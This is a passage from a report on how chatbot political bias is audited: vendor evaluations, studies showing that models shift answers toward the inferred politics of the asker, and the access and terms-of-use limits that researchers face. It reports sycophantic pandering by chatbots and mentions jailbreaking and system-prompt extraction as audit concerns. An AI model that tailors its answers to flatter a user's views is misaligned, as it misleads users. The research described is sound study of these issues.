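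Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated the answers they considered unslanted highest for quality. Telling a model to be neutral also reduced the slant they perceived. These findings are the best evidence that Americans' ideas of neutrality overlap. Perceived slant is a less reliable measure of neutrality on questions of fact, because a true answer will look slanted if enough respondents believe something false. Hall's team chose topics with no clear right answer, and he stresses that neutrality and truth are different goals.

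### How OpenAI and Anthropic test themselves

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October of that year, describes a test of about 500 prompts. They cover 100 topics, each with five questions that range from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. On the Mexican border, for instance, the first asks why the country pays for racist militarisation while children die, and the last asks why the army isn't stopping an invasion. A version of GPT-5 then grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

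- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several are legitimate;
- refusing to engage without a valid reason.

OpenAI's test scores bias from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Angry liberal prompts led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any sign of political bias. But most people ask ChatGPT about other things, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. The test left out web search, which many users rely on for news.

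Anthropic's test uses mirrored prompts. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and the other that it weakens it. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally good, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused. The Decoder reported the first even-handedness scores as 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

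Even auditors who accept the mirrored-prompt standard can apply it differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded a sample, it sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer only remarked that the issue was complex. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, model graders agreed with one another on 92–94% of pairs, while human graders agreed on only 85%. The models are more consistent than people, but they could be making the same mistakes as one another.

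Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, and outsiders have used the method. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) applied it to 12,318 pairs of answers from eleven models in sixteen languages. Their chosen grader marked 14.5% of the pairs as uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. But when they gave the same pairs to three graders from different developers, the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That eleven-point spread is far wider than the three-point gap between Gemini and Sonnet in Anthropic's ranking.

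Hall objects that companies should not grade themselves, just as students do not mark their own exams. His team also found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. (He discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which competes with both companies, on unrelated matters.)

### How the answer depends on who asks

Language models tend to tell people what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tests whether this affects political audits too. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek the Political Compass, a political quiz from Pew and 1,540 items from Pew's surveys of Americans. They knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered the survey items, so they could measure which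 party a model's answers were closer to.

All six models leaned left on all three sets when the questions had no introduction. Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 survey items that divided the parties most and added a sentence before each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". They did not change the questions.

| Sentence before the question | Share of items answered more like Democrats (range over six models) |
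|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Asker is a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Asker is a conservative Republican | 14–43% |
| Asker is a university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of no sentence |

On average, the Republican sentence moved the answers about eight times as far as the Democratic one. Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models already treat an unidentified questioner as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. On the 30 most partisan items, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. When asked to describe the unidentified questioner, the models nearly always mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

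Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. When the models rated the unidentified questioner's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, close to the midpoint. The models may also have read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably accounts for part of the effect, but note that the models furthest left at the start moved furthest right, as they would if they were adapting to an audience. Models that were only following an instruction could show the same pattern, because those furthest left had the most room to move, and the study covered only six models. Stronger evidence of adaptation is that the models also shifted right, though less, when the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which isn't a request for a conservative's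 opinion.

The same study found a flaw in the Political Compass. By Törnberg and Schimmel's coding, agreement counts as right-wing on 36 of the 62 statements and as left-wing on 20. The other six are not political. Someone who agreed with every statement would score 0.26 to the right on a scale from −1 to 1. Language models, like people, tend to agree with statements, so the imbalance should push their scores to the right. They still score left, so the flaw cannot explain their left lean and makes the evidence for it stronger.

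A bias score from a single prompt therefore mixes the model's own tendency with its guess about the asker and the slant of the questions. An auditor who sends GPT-5 the bare questions will find it closer to Democrats on at least 70% of them, while one who adds the Republican sentence will get about 15%. Both measurements are correct, and partisans can cite whichever suits them. Chatbots can also adjust to users who don't state their politics. In *AI Pandering* (2026), simulated users of this kind talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccines, and the chatbots moved towards the user's view in 60–90% of conversations.

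The single-prompt score may still describe what a user with no obvious politics would get, because answers on the most partisan items barely changed when the asker claimed to be a student, a retiree or an ordinary American.

Repeating a prompt, as the Washington Post did, reduces random error but not the effects of who asks or how the prompt is worded. Amayuelas and colleagues measured where a model's neutral texts fell between its own arguments for and against. They found that 88% of the variation was among texts from the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, mainly because of the wording. A sound audit therefore needs many wordings and several kinds of asker, which multiplies the number of prompts.

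### From a missing standard to missing audits

These disagreements could deter auditors. Without a shared standard, anyone who dislikes a finding can dismiss it as partisan. Findings that are easy to dismiss earn researchers less credit and attract more attacks, so researchers may choose to study something else.

The first premise is mostly true, although Hall's survey shows more agreement between Democrats and Republicans about slant than the argument implies. Dismissals are also easy to find. Fortune (2025) placed Anthropic's test in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", and The Decoder wrote that Anthropic was probably responding to that pressure, though the company had not said so. The conservative magazine City Journal, by contrast, warned against relying solely on academic studies or the companies' own audits.

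The premise about credit is much weaker, because papers on political bias keep appearing. By mid-2025 Hagendorff could cite more than a dozen that reported a left lean. He thought many used poor methods but found their number convincing. Academics earn credit mainly from other academics, who can value a careful measurement without agreeing on what neutrality is. Chen, Burakowski and de Jong (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, still describe systematic studies as limited, and they responded by building another measure from thousands of votes in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments.

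The lack of a standard may encourage one-off papers, because a new measure of neutrality counts as an original contribution, while a repeat of last year's test is hard to publish as one. If so, it helps explain why one-off tests are common, why long-running audits are rare, and why their results are hard to compare. It can't be the whole explanation, because sustained audits of what models say about election dates and voting rules also seem to be scarce, and those questions have answers that can be checked.

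Auditors of AI models could plausibly face attacks, since companies and politicians have attacked researchers who studied social media. An agreed definition of neutrality would not necessarily protect auditors, because partisans also attack findings that rest on clear standards.

Auditors can avoid part of the problem by reporting what a model does without judging it. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes a test that asks a model a set of open questions on a topic, asks them again later and converts all the answers into numbers that represent their meaning. If the two batches differ by more than random shuffling of the answers would produce, the test reports a change. In trials where the researchers secretly altered a model's instructions, for example to let a conspiracy theory influence its answers, the test was right at least 95% of the time. The test needs no definition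 of neutrality, but it can't show whether the new answers are better than the old ones, and it would miss a model that had been one-sided from the start.

Auditors who only describe a model's answers still have to choose topics, and readers will judge the results by their own standards. If an auditor reports that refusals on abortion have doubled, each side will want to know whose questions the model refused. But the auditor can publish the answers and let others argue about whether they are neutral, so the lack of an agreed standard is a poor reason not to keep a record.

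### Do auditors' own politics shape the tests?

Conservatives also object that most academics lean left and may design their tests accordingly. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) studied 158 researchers in 71 teams who had all received the same data on immigration and public support for social programmes. The teams' results tended to match their views on immigration policy. Borjas and Breznau wrote in City Journal that half of the researchers wanted looser immigration laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones, and that the study's findings lent "some credence to conservatives' complaints of bias".

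A reanalysis soon weakened that evidence. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* reports that a coding error had excluded four teams whose results contradicted the pattern. With those teams included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The study therefore offers little evidence for or against the charge that researchers' politics influence their findings.

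The published work on chatbots also counts against the charge that left-leaning academics design tests to protect left-leaning models. If they did, their papers should report neutrality, but most report a left lean and call it a problem. Hagendorff complains that they do so too readily. His own paper is better evidence for the conservative side, since he argues openly that models should have left-wing values.

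Auditors' politics probably matter most under the accuracy standard, where somebody has to decide which questions the evidence has settled. Borjas and Breznau recommend looking at the results of many teams instead of trusting one. This is fairly easy with chatbots because their answers can be stored. Teams with different politics could score the same answers, each by its own standard, and readers could see how much the verdict depends on who scored them.

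## How social media researchers gained and lost access

An auditor who doubts a finding about a chatbot can usually ask it the same questions again, but social media researchers have seldom been able to repeat a test this way. What Facebook shows a user depends on that user's friends, location and history, so an outsider who wants to know what people saw needs help from the users or from the company. For most of the past two decades, the company decided whether to help researchers.

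*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) is a live write-up of a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. In her account, platforms at first had no APIs, then offered them voluntarily, then withdrew them. Since about 2023, European law has forced platforms to provide some access again. In the meantime, researchers used data from volunteers or accepted invitations to work with the companies.

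### Open APIs and Cambridge Analytica

In 2006 Facebook and Twitter opened APIs so that other firms would build apps for their sites. Academics used the same APIs to collect posts cheaply and in bulk, without needing approval for their research questions. Facebook's API also let an app gather information about its users' friends, who had not consented. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million people this way. He passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

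Facebook had already stopped apps from collecting friends' data when newspapers exposed the Cambridge Analytica affair in March 2018. It then restricted its APIs much further, and researchers lost the simplest way to collect even public posts from pages and groups. Facebook cited privacy, and the concern was reasonable. An academic had given Cambridge Analytica users' data, which he had collected through a quiz that few users could have told from ordinary research.

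That spring Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to try to replace open access with supervised access. Academics would choose the projects, charitable foundations would pay for them, and Facebook would supply the data but have no right to approve the papers. Facebook took until early 2020 to deliver the main dataset, which covered web links that people had shared and included random noise to protect individuals. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the dataset with a report that Facebook had published and found that the numbers did not match. Facebook had left out about half of its American users, the ones whose politics it could not infer. Researchers had worked with the data for more than a year with no way to check it against the original.

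### Data from volunteers

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University collected adverts without relying on Facebook for data. For their project, the Ad Observatory, they asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the adverts Facebook and YouTube showed them. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, they wanted to learn how the platforms decide who sees which adverts, especially political ones.

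Shortly before the 2020 election, Facebook sent the team a letter demanding that it stop. Edelson told the Wall Street Journal that the team would stop only if Facebook did the work itself, according to Platformer's *Facebook scrapes some researchers*. Facebook said it would not act until well after the election. On 3 August 2021, it disabled the researchers' accounts, apps and pages.

Facebook said the extension evaded its detection systems and scraped usernames, adverts and links to user profiles, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*. ITPro wrote that the extension looked only inside an advert's frame and collected no comments or other details about users. Both descriptions could be accurate, because advertisers also have usernames and profiles.

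The company also cited a privacy programme that it ran under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The order came from a $5 billion settlement over Cambridge Analytica (Columbia Journalism Review, *Facebook’s excuses for shutting down research ring hollow*, 2021). Within two days, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that it was inaccurate to suggest the order required Facebook's action, and that Facebook had since acknowledged this (*Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, 2021). He also said the order did not stop the company from "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest", as quoted in a letter to Facebook from members of the U.S. Senate (2021). Facebook therefore chose not to make an exception for the Ad Observatory that the order would have allowed.

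Facebook's motive is harder to establish. Edelson pointed out that Facebook disabled the accounts hours after her team told the company it was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The timing may not have been a coincidence, but Facebook had already objected to the project before that study began, and had threatened it in autumn 2020.

Facebook offered academics its own research tool, but according to Platformer, they complained that they had to use it on a laptop supplied by Facebook, where they could not run their own software on the data. The shutdown also affected people outside New York University. In a statement quoted by Flux (2021), the team said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists had relied on its data, including for a project on vaccine misinformation.

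AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, had recruited volunteers in a similar way to study which posts Instagram showed them. It ended the project in July 2021 after what Marsh, who works for AlgorithmWatch, and Seiling describe as a threat from Facebook (*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, 2026). Both teams could start without permission because their volunteers supplied the data, but neither found a way to continue in the same form once Facebook objected.

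### Meta's 2020 election studies

In the same autumn that Facebook told the New York University team to stop, it was running a much larger study with academics it had chosen. Seventeen of them joined the company's researchers for field experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the presidential election. The project is usually called the Meta 2020 studies, after the name the company adopted in 2021.

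The experiments changed what consenting users saw for about three months. One replaced the usual algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Another removed posts that friends had reshared, and a third showed fewer posts from sources that shared the user's politics. The team compared participants' survey answers with those of people whose feeds had stayed the same. A separate study used Facebook's records to see which political news liberal and conservative users had seen. No outsider could have altered so many people's feeds or obtained those records.

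*Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023. The algorithms strongly influenced what people saw and how much they used the sites, and liberals and conservatives saw markedly different political news, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* Altering the feeds did not shift political attitudes or make participants less polarised, but those who saw no reshared posts ended up knowing less about politics. The results cover three months of one campaign and people who had mostly used the sites for years, so they cannot show what a decade of Facebook did to American politics, or what would happen if everybody's feed changed at once.

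Michael Wagner, a professor of mass communication at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project throughout and assessed it in *Science*. He found the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but concluded that nobody should copy the arrangement because "it was independence by permission from Meta". He discusses that phrase in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

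Wagner objected partly because Meta held all the data and gave the academics only certain kinds (University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*). He also said that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. He told a reporter that one could read this as an attempt to make the first headlines say that Facebook needed no new regulation, but he did not claim to know the motive (University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*). He thought Meta had mostly kept its promises to the academics.

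The academics replied that they had the final say over the papers' conclusions. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions* (2023) adds that the company did not pay them and that they did not answer to it. This may well be true, and it addresses the suspicion that Meta altered the findings. But Wagner's complaint was that Meta decided which data existed for the academics to analyse, and that they could not have started the work without the company and cannot repeat it now.

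After publication, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to the evidence that key features of its platforms do not, by themselves, cause harmful polarisation. Several of the academics disagreed with the company's reading of their work, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. They were evidently free to contradict Meta in public, but outside critics could not reanalyse the data without the company's agreement, so none could speak about it with Meta's authority.

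The political scientist Kevin Munger accepts Wagner's verdict and goes further. Giglietto's *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* summarises Munger's view that the project was the best social science of its kind but still not good enough. He argues that it produced precise numbers about platforms that change too fast for anyone to repeat the experiments, and that its papers defined "echo chamber" inconsistently. He wants regulators to make platforms measure and disclose their own effects, but outsiders would still need access to check those disclosures.

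### The end of the free tools

Researchers without an invitation still had two good free sources. From 2021, Twitter let approved academics search its whole archive through a free research API. CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Meta, showed academics and journalists how public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Twitter, now X, withdrew the API in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, writes that the current "post-API" environment began with these two closures.

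Platforms still gave privacy as a reason for limiting access. Weller recalls that they called their data highly sensitive and said researchers would handle it carelessly, while selling the same data to paying customers. Customers could buy access from X for $5,000 a month, and Marsh and Seiling report that X steered rejected academic applicants towards its paid plans. A company may reasonably want payment for answering millions of requests, but that is a financial reason for limiting access. Privacy better justifies withholding private messages or records of who saw what than withholding public posts.

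The closures stopped some research. In September 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of people who study platforms, surveyed 167 researchers at the request of Reuters. They reported cancelling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies of X. The figure comes only from people who chose to reply, and it includes studies that were changed rather than lost. X had also changed in many other ways that year, so the survey cannot show how much of the loss was due to the price of data.

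### A legal right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to data. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, a policy paper, calls this requirement "a significant shift" from earlier arrangements, which no law had regulated. Article 40 has separate rules for data that anyone can see and data that only the company holds.

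| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Covers | What anyone can see on the service | Records that only the company holds |
| Who qualifies | Researchers with no commercial interest who can keep the data secure | The same, if they also belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge |
| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, most often Ireland |

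Under both rules, the research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU. The Act's examples include harm to elections and civic discourse, so a study of political content should qualify. The Act requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests but, like AEF-1, does not address ties to a party or campaign.

#### The fine on X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. According to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the Commission found that X's blue checkmarks deceived users, that its public archive of adverts did not meet the DSA's requirements and that it obstructed researchers. The obstruction accounted for €40 million of the fine. In January, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee made details public by releasing a copy of the decision, which they called proof of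 European censorship.

Marsh and Seiling reviewed that copy. For the first five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who dealt with applications, all part-time. Some applicants waited more than a month for a reply, though X gave them two weeks to answer its questions. X often asked about one point and then rejected the application on another. It also turned away people outside the EU, which the law does not allow.

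The decision also shows how the Commission interprets Article 40(12), which other platforms will have to consider. Under this interpretation, researchers can live anywhere and don't need to belong to an institution. They can study both how a service is designed and how people use it. High prices for public data can be unlawful. The Commission also found that contracts forbidding researchers to collect public data themselves directly contradict the article, so eligible researchers may scrape a platform's public pages without asking first. X could still detect and block them, and they would then have to show that they qualify.

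X, which has also sued researchers, is contesting the fine. On 16 February 2026 Musk, X.AI Holdings and two of X's companies filed three cases against the Commission, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. X.AI Holdings argues, among other things, that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly and fined it for a period before it existed (Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026)). If the court agrees that the Commission read the article too broadly, researchers could also lose the protection for scraping.

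X has meanwhile promised to comply. Its plan includes free access for eligible researchers, faster decisions and new terms that no longer forbid them to scrape public data. The board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of how X proposed to have the changes audited. The Commission accepted it with some clarifications in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

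X is not typical in how it handles researchers' applications for data. Germany's Weizenbaum Institute tracks applications that researchers report to it, and Bruns notes that X has rejected about three-quarters of those it received, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters. The figures may leave out many applicants who chose not to report, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a company's attitude still greatly affects access, even where the law is the same.

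Researchers have no obvious remedy when a platform refuses them access. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, writes that the case law has not settled whether individuals can sue over a breach of the Act or must leave enforcement to regulators. Even if they can sue, a lawsuit would outlast most research grants.

#### Requests for internal data

The rules for access to internal data took longer. On 2 July 2025, the Commission adopted a delegated act setting out the detailed procedure, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025). Researchers could apply for access from late October.

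DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes, from the applicants' side, one team's request for TikTok's data. The team applied on the day the application portal opened, and two of its members had already taken part in a trial of the procedure. The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. It found that the team had failed five of the seven conditions. In its view, the applicants had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers, explained well enough that they were independent of commercial interests, or shown that they could keep the data secure. TikTok played no part in the refusal, because the regulator decides first.

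By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, on subjects that included illegal content, advertising and AI features (European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026)). A Commission official said that week that no applicant had obtained any data yet, though he thought the process was improving (Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September, Weller said regulators had still not approved any requests.

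The requirements Weller lists help explain the delay. Applicants need a data management plan, an assessment of the risks to people's privacy, and security that meets international standards. A study of three platforms takes three applications. Researchers also have to describe records they have never seen, because they can only guess what a company stores. Someone who wants to study an election cannot wait a year for an answer, although a year is not long for a new legal procedure and later applicants will be able to learn from the early refusals.

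### Whether the law covers chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA has no category for chatbots, so the Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", like Google Search and Bing. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. Researchers therefore cannot yet use Article 40 to demand data from the company.

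ChatGPT is the only stand-alone chatbot designated so far, but the law also covers some AI answers that appear inside services already subject to it. Grok, which is built into X, was under investigation before ChatGPT was designated (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, are covered as part of Google Search. AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests for internal data about them, to learn how many people read the summary without clicking through to a website. An analysis of ChatGPT's designation says that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access for this work, but AlgorithmWatch itself, in Weller's later statement, describes only a request.

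*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) raises a more serious doubt about whether the law covers all ChatGPT conversations. The designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. Many conversations never involve a search, and the Commission does not appear to have said whether its decision covers them. If a user asks ChatGPT which party has the better policy on pensions and it answers without searching, the law may not apply. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they accept that this argument may fail.

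If that succeeds, Article 40(12) would entitle researchers to publicly accessible data on ChatGPT's interface. On X this means millions of posts, but ChatGPT has no equivalent because each answer appears on one person's screen. The right might still help auditors if an answer that anyone can get by typing a question counts as public data. The Commission's reasoning about scraping would then let an eligible researcher use a script to question the app, even if OpenAI's terms forbade it, making it much easier to test the deployed product in bulk. No court or regulator has ruled on this point, and X's challenge could overturn the Commission's reasoning.

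Article 40(4) could reach further, to records that only OpenAI has. A research group could ask how many people in Germany asked ChatGPT about the parties before an election, and how often it refused to answer. OpenAI would have stronger privacy objections than X has, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Requests for counts and averages would be easier to justify than requests for the conversations themselves. If a regulator took as long over the first such request as Ireland's did over the one for TikTok data, a group that applied in January would get a decision in late spring, and the decision might well be a rejection.

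### Feeds and chatbots compared

Chatbot auditors can find out how a model answers a question without a company's records or data from a volunteer's browser, an advantage social media researchers never had. But they can learn only some of what people want to know this way.

| What a researcher wants to know | Social media feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| How the system responds to a chosen input | Needs false accounts or volunteers, because a feed depends on a user's history | Anyone can ask |
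| What people posted or asked | Posts are often public | Conversations are private unless a user shares them |
| What the system showed to real people | Only the users and the company can see | Only the users and the company can see |
| How it affects people | Large tests of the real feed need the company | Researchers can recruit people and have them talk to a model through an API |
| What a company can take away | Data, tools and accounts | Accounts and old models |

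The first row matters most for audits of political answers. Cen and colleagues could question twelve models almost daily during the 2024 campaign, while the academics who wanted to alter Facebook's feeds in 2020 needed Meta's agreement and had to share the work with its staff. Every chatbot audit described so far could begin without a company's agreement, so a lack of data cannot be what keeps people from repeating them.

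A chatbot company has less reason to close its API than Twitter had. Twitter gave academics free access and made most of its money from advertising, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so an auditor who pays the normal price is a customer. The companies could still raise prices. But when Facebook shut down the Ad Observatory, more than two dozen other researchers and journalists lost their data too. Closing one chatbot auditor's account would do less damage, because other auditors have their own accounts.

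In the third row, chatbots give researchers no better access than feeds do, and in one respect the access is worse. A scholar of Twitter could read what politicians and voters had posted, but nobody outside OpenAI can read what ChatGPT told people who asked about the midterms unless those people share it. An auditor can show that a model leans left on thirty questions without knowing whether users ask those questions, how they word them or what the chatbot has stored about them. Metaxa and Engler can measure a rise in refusals on abortion, but not how many users were refused.

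AI companies have data on how people use their models. OpenAI used such data to estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any political bias, so outsiders can criticise its method but cannot recalculate the figure. Volunteers for the Ad Observatory installed a browser extension that copied the adverts they saw, and ChatGPT users could allow a partial check by sharing their conversations in the same way. But conversations are much more private than adverts, and people willing to share them may not ask about politics in the way that others do.

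## What terms of use forbid and what the law makes of a breach

An auditor can test a chatbot without the company's records but usually needs an account, and opening one means accepting the company's terms of use. These terms restrict automating access, inventing identities and trying to get past a model's safeguards, but an auditor may have good reasons to do all three. A company that objects can close the account or, in principle, sue.

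Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They found that the rules varied substantially in how strict and specific they were, and raised particular complications for computational social science, the field that produces many political audits.

### The app and the API

For an auditor, the terms differ mainly between the app and the API. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals, forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". A script that types questions into ChatGPT and saves the replies does this. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid automated access to the Claude app but exempt anyone using an API key. Both companies sell API access under separate contracts, OpenAI's services agreement and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.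 Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to both the app and the API. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

| What an auditor might do | In the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Send questions by script | Both companies forbid it | Both allow it |
| Get past a model's safeguards | Both forbid it, though Anthropic can authorise it | The same |
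| Train a model on the answers | OpenAI forbids competing models; Anthropic requires permission for any model | The same, but OpenAI allows some classifiers that the customer keeps private |
| Register with false details | Both forbid it | OpenAI forbids it; Anthropic forbids getting round its sign-up process |

The API column for OpenAI follows the May 2025 version of its agreement, which OpenAI replaced on 1 January 2026, as ConductAtlas records.

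The current rule on automation would forbid the bots that Damião and colleagues used to question ChatGPT in 2024, but not the Washington Post's test, which used APIs.

#### Safeguards

Most political questions do not bypass any safeguards. An auditor who asks which party has the better pensions policy is using the product as intended. Tests of what a model refuses to write are less straightforward. Anthropic's policy forbids customers from using Claude to promote violence against individuals or to generate misleading information about candidates, and it covers customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service. The Oversight Board used such a service to reach the models it tested, and some of its prompts asked for a justification of violence against a named leader. Read literally, the current policy would forbid those prompts, even though the Board was testing whether the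 model would refuse them.

Anthropic can authorise exceptions. It lets some users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, but the policy lists no such programme for research on elections.

OpenAI also forbids attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services. This might prohibit auditors from getting ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt, which would be useful evidence of how the company handles politics. The terms do not make clear whether a system prompt counts as an underlying component.

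#### Using and publishing the answers

OpenAI's customers own the answers they receive, so its terms generally let an auditor publish them. Anthropic also gives users whatever rights it has in Claude's answers, if they comply with its terms. Training a model on the answers is more restricted. An auditor would need Anthropic's permission to use Claude's answers to train a small model that recognises refusals. OpenAI's API agreement lets customers build this kind of classifier if they do not distribute it. An auditor who shares the classifier so that others can check how it labelled the answers loses this exception, although OpenAI would still have to argue that a refusal detector competes with its products.

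OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research on its API and mentions "safety or bias problems" as something outsiders should be able to study. But the May 2025 agreement bars each side from putting the other's name on its websites or in its media without written permission. The clause is presumably about marketing, but its wording would also cover a customer's web page reporting that an OpenAI model leans left. If the two documents conflict, the agreement takes precedence. OpenAI would look foolish using the clause against research it had invited, but a cautious university lawyer would notice the clause.

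Anthropic's terms for the app are broader still, forbidding conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". A finding that Claude favours one party could well harm Anthropic's reputation, so the company could cite this clause against almost any critical audit of the app.

#### Google, Meta and xAI

According to ConductAtlas, Google may allow otherwise forbidden uses of Gemini for educational or scientific reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Google decides when these exceptions apply, and the penalty for misjudging them could be severe. ConductAtlas' *Safety Filter Circumvention Prohibition* warns that someone who gets round Gemini's filters can lose their whole Google account, which for many academics would include their email and documents.

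Meta's and xAI's chatbots also run inside Facebook and X, so an auditor who automates them there may lose a social media account too. The Ad Observatory's researchers lost theirs over a different kind of research. X's promise to let eligible researchers scrape public data may not cover a private exchange with Grok. Meta's downloadable Llama models avoid this risk because auditors can run them without a Meta account.

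### Why companies have these rules

Companies restrict political requests partly to prevent misuse. An auditor testing the safeguards can ask for the same false story about polling stations as someone who wants to mislead voters, and the company sees only the prompt. If it exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, people trying to get around the rules would soon make the same claim.

AI companies also want to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation usually requires many varied prompts and a stored copy of every reply, as does a large audit. A company looking only at its traffic might therefore struggle to tell a project like that of Cen and colleagues from a competitor's attempt to copy its model.

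Privacy is a good reason to stop outsiders from logging in to other people's accounts or collecting their conversations. It hardly applies to an auditor's own test questions, which contain no one else's private information. A financial reason to forbid scripts in the app is that app users pay a flat fee or nothing, while API customers pay for what they use.

These reasons support some limits on automation and jailbreaking (using prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), but they do not justify forbidding an audit to spare the company embarrassment.

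### The 2024 survey of developers

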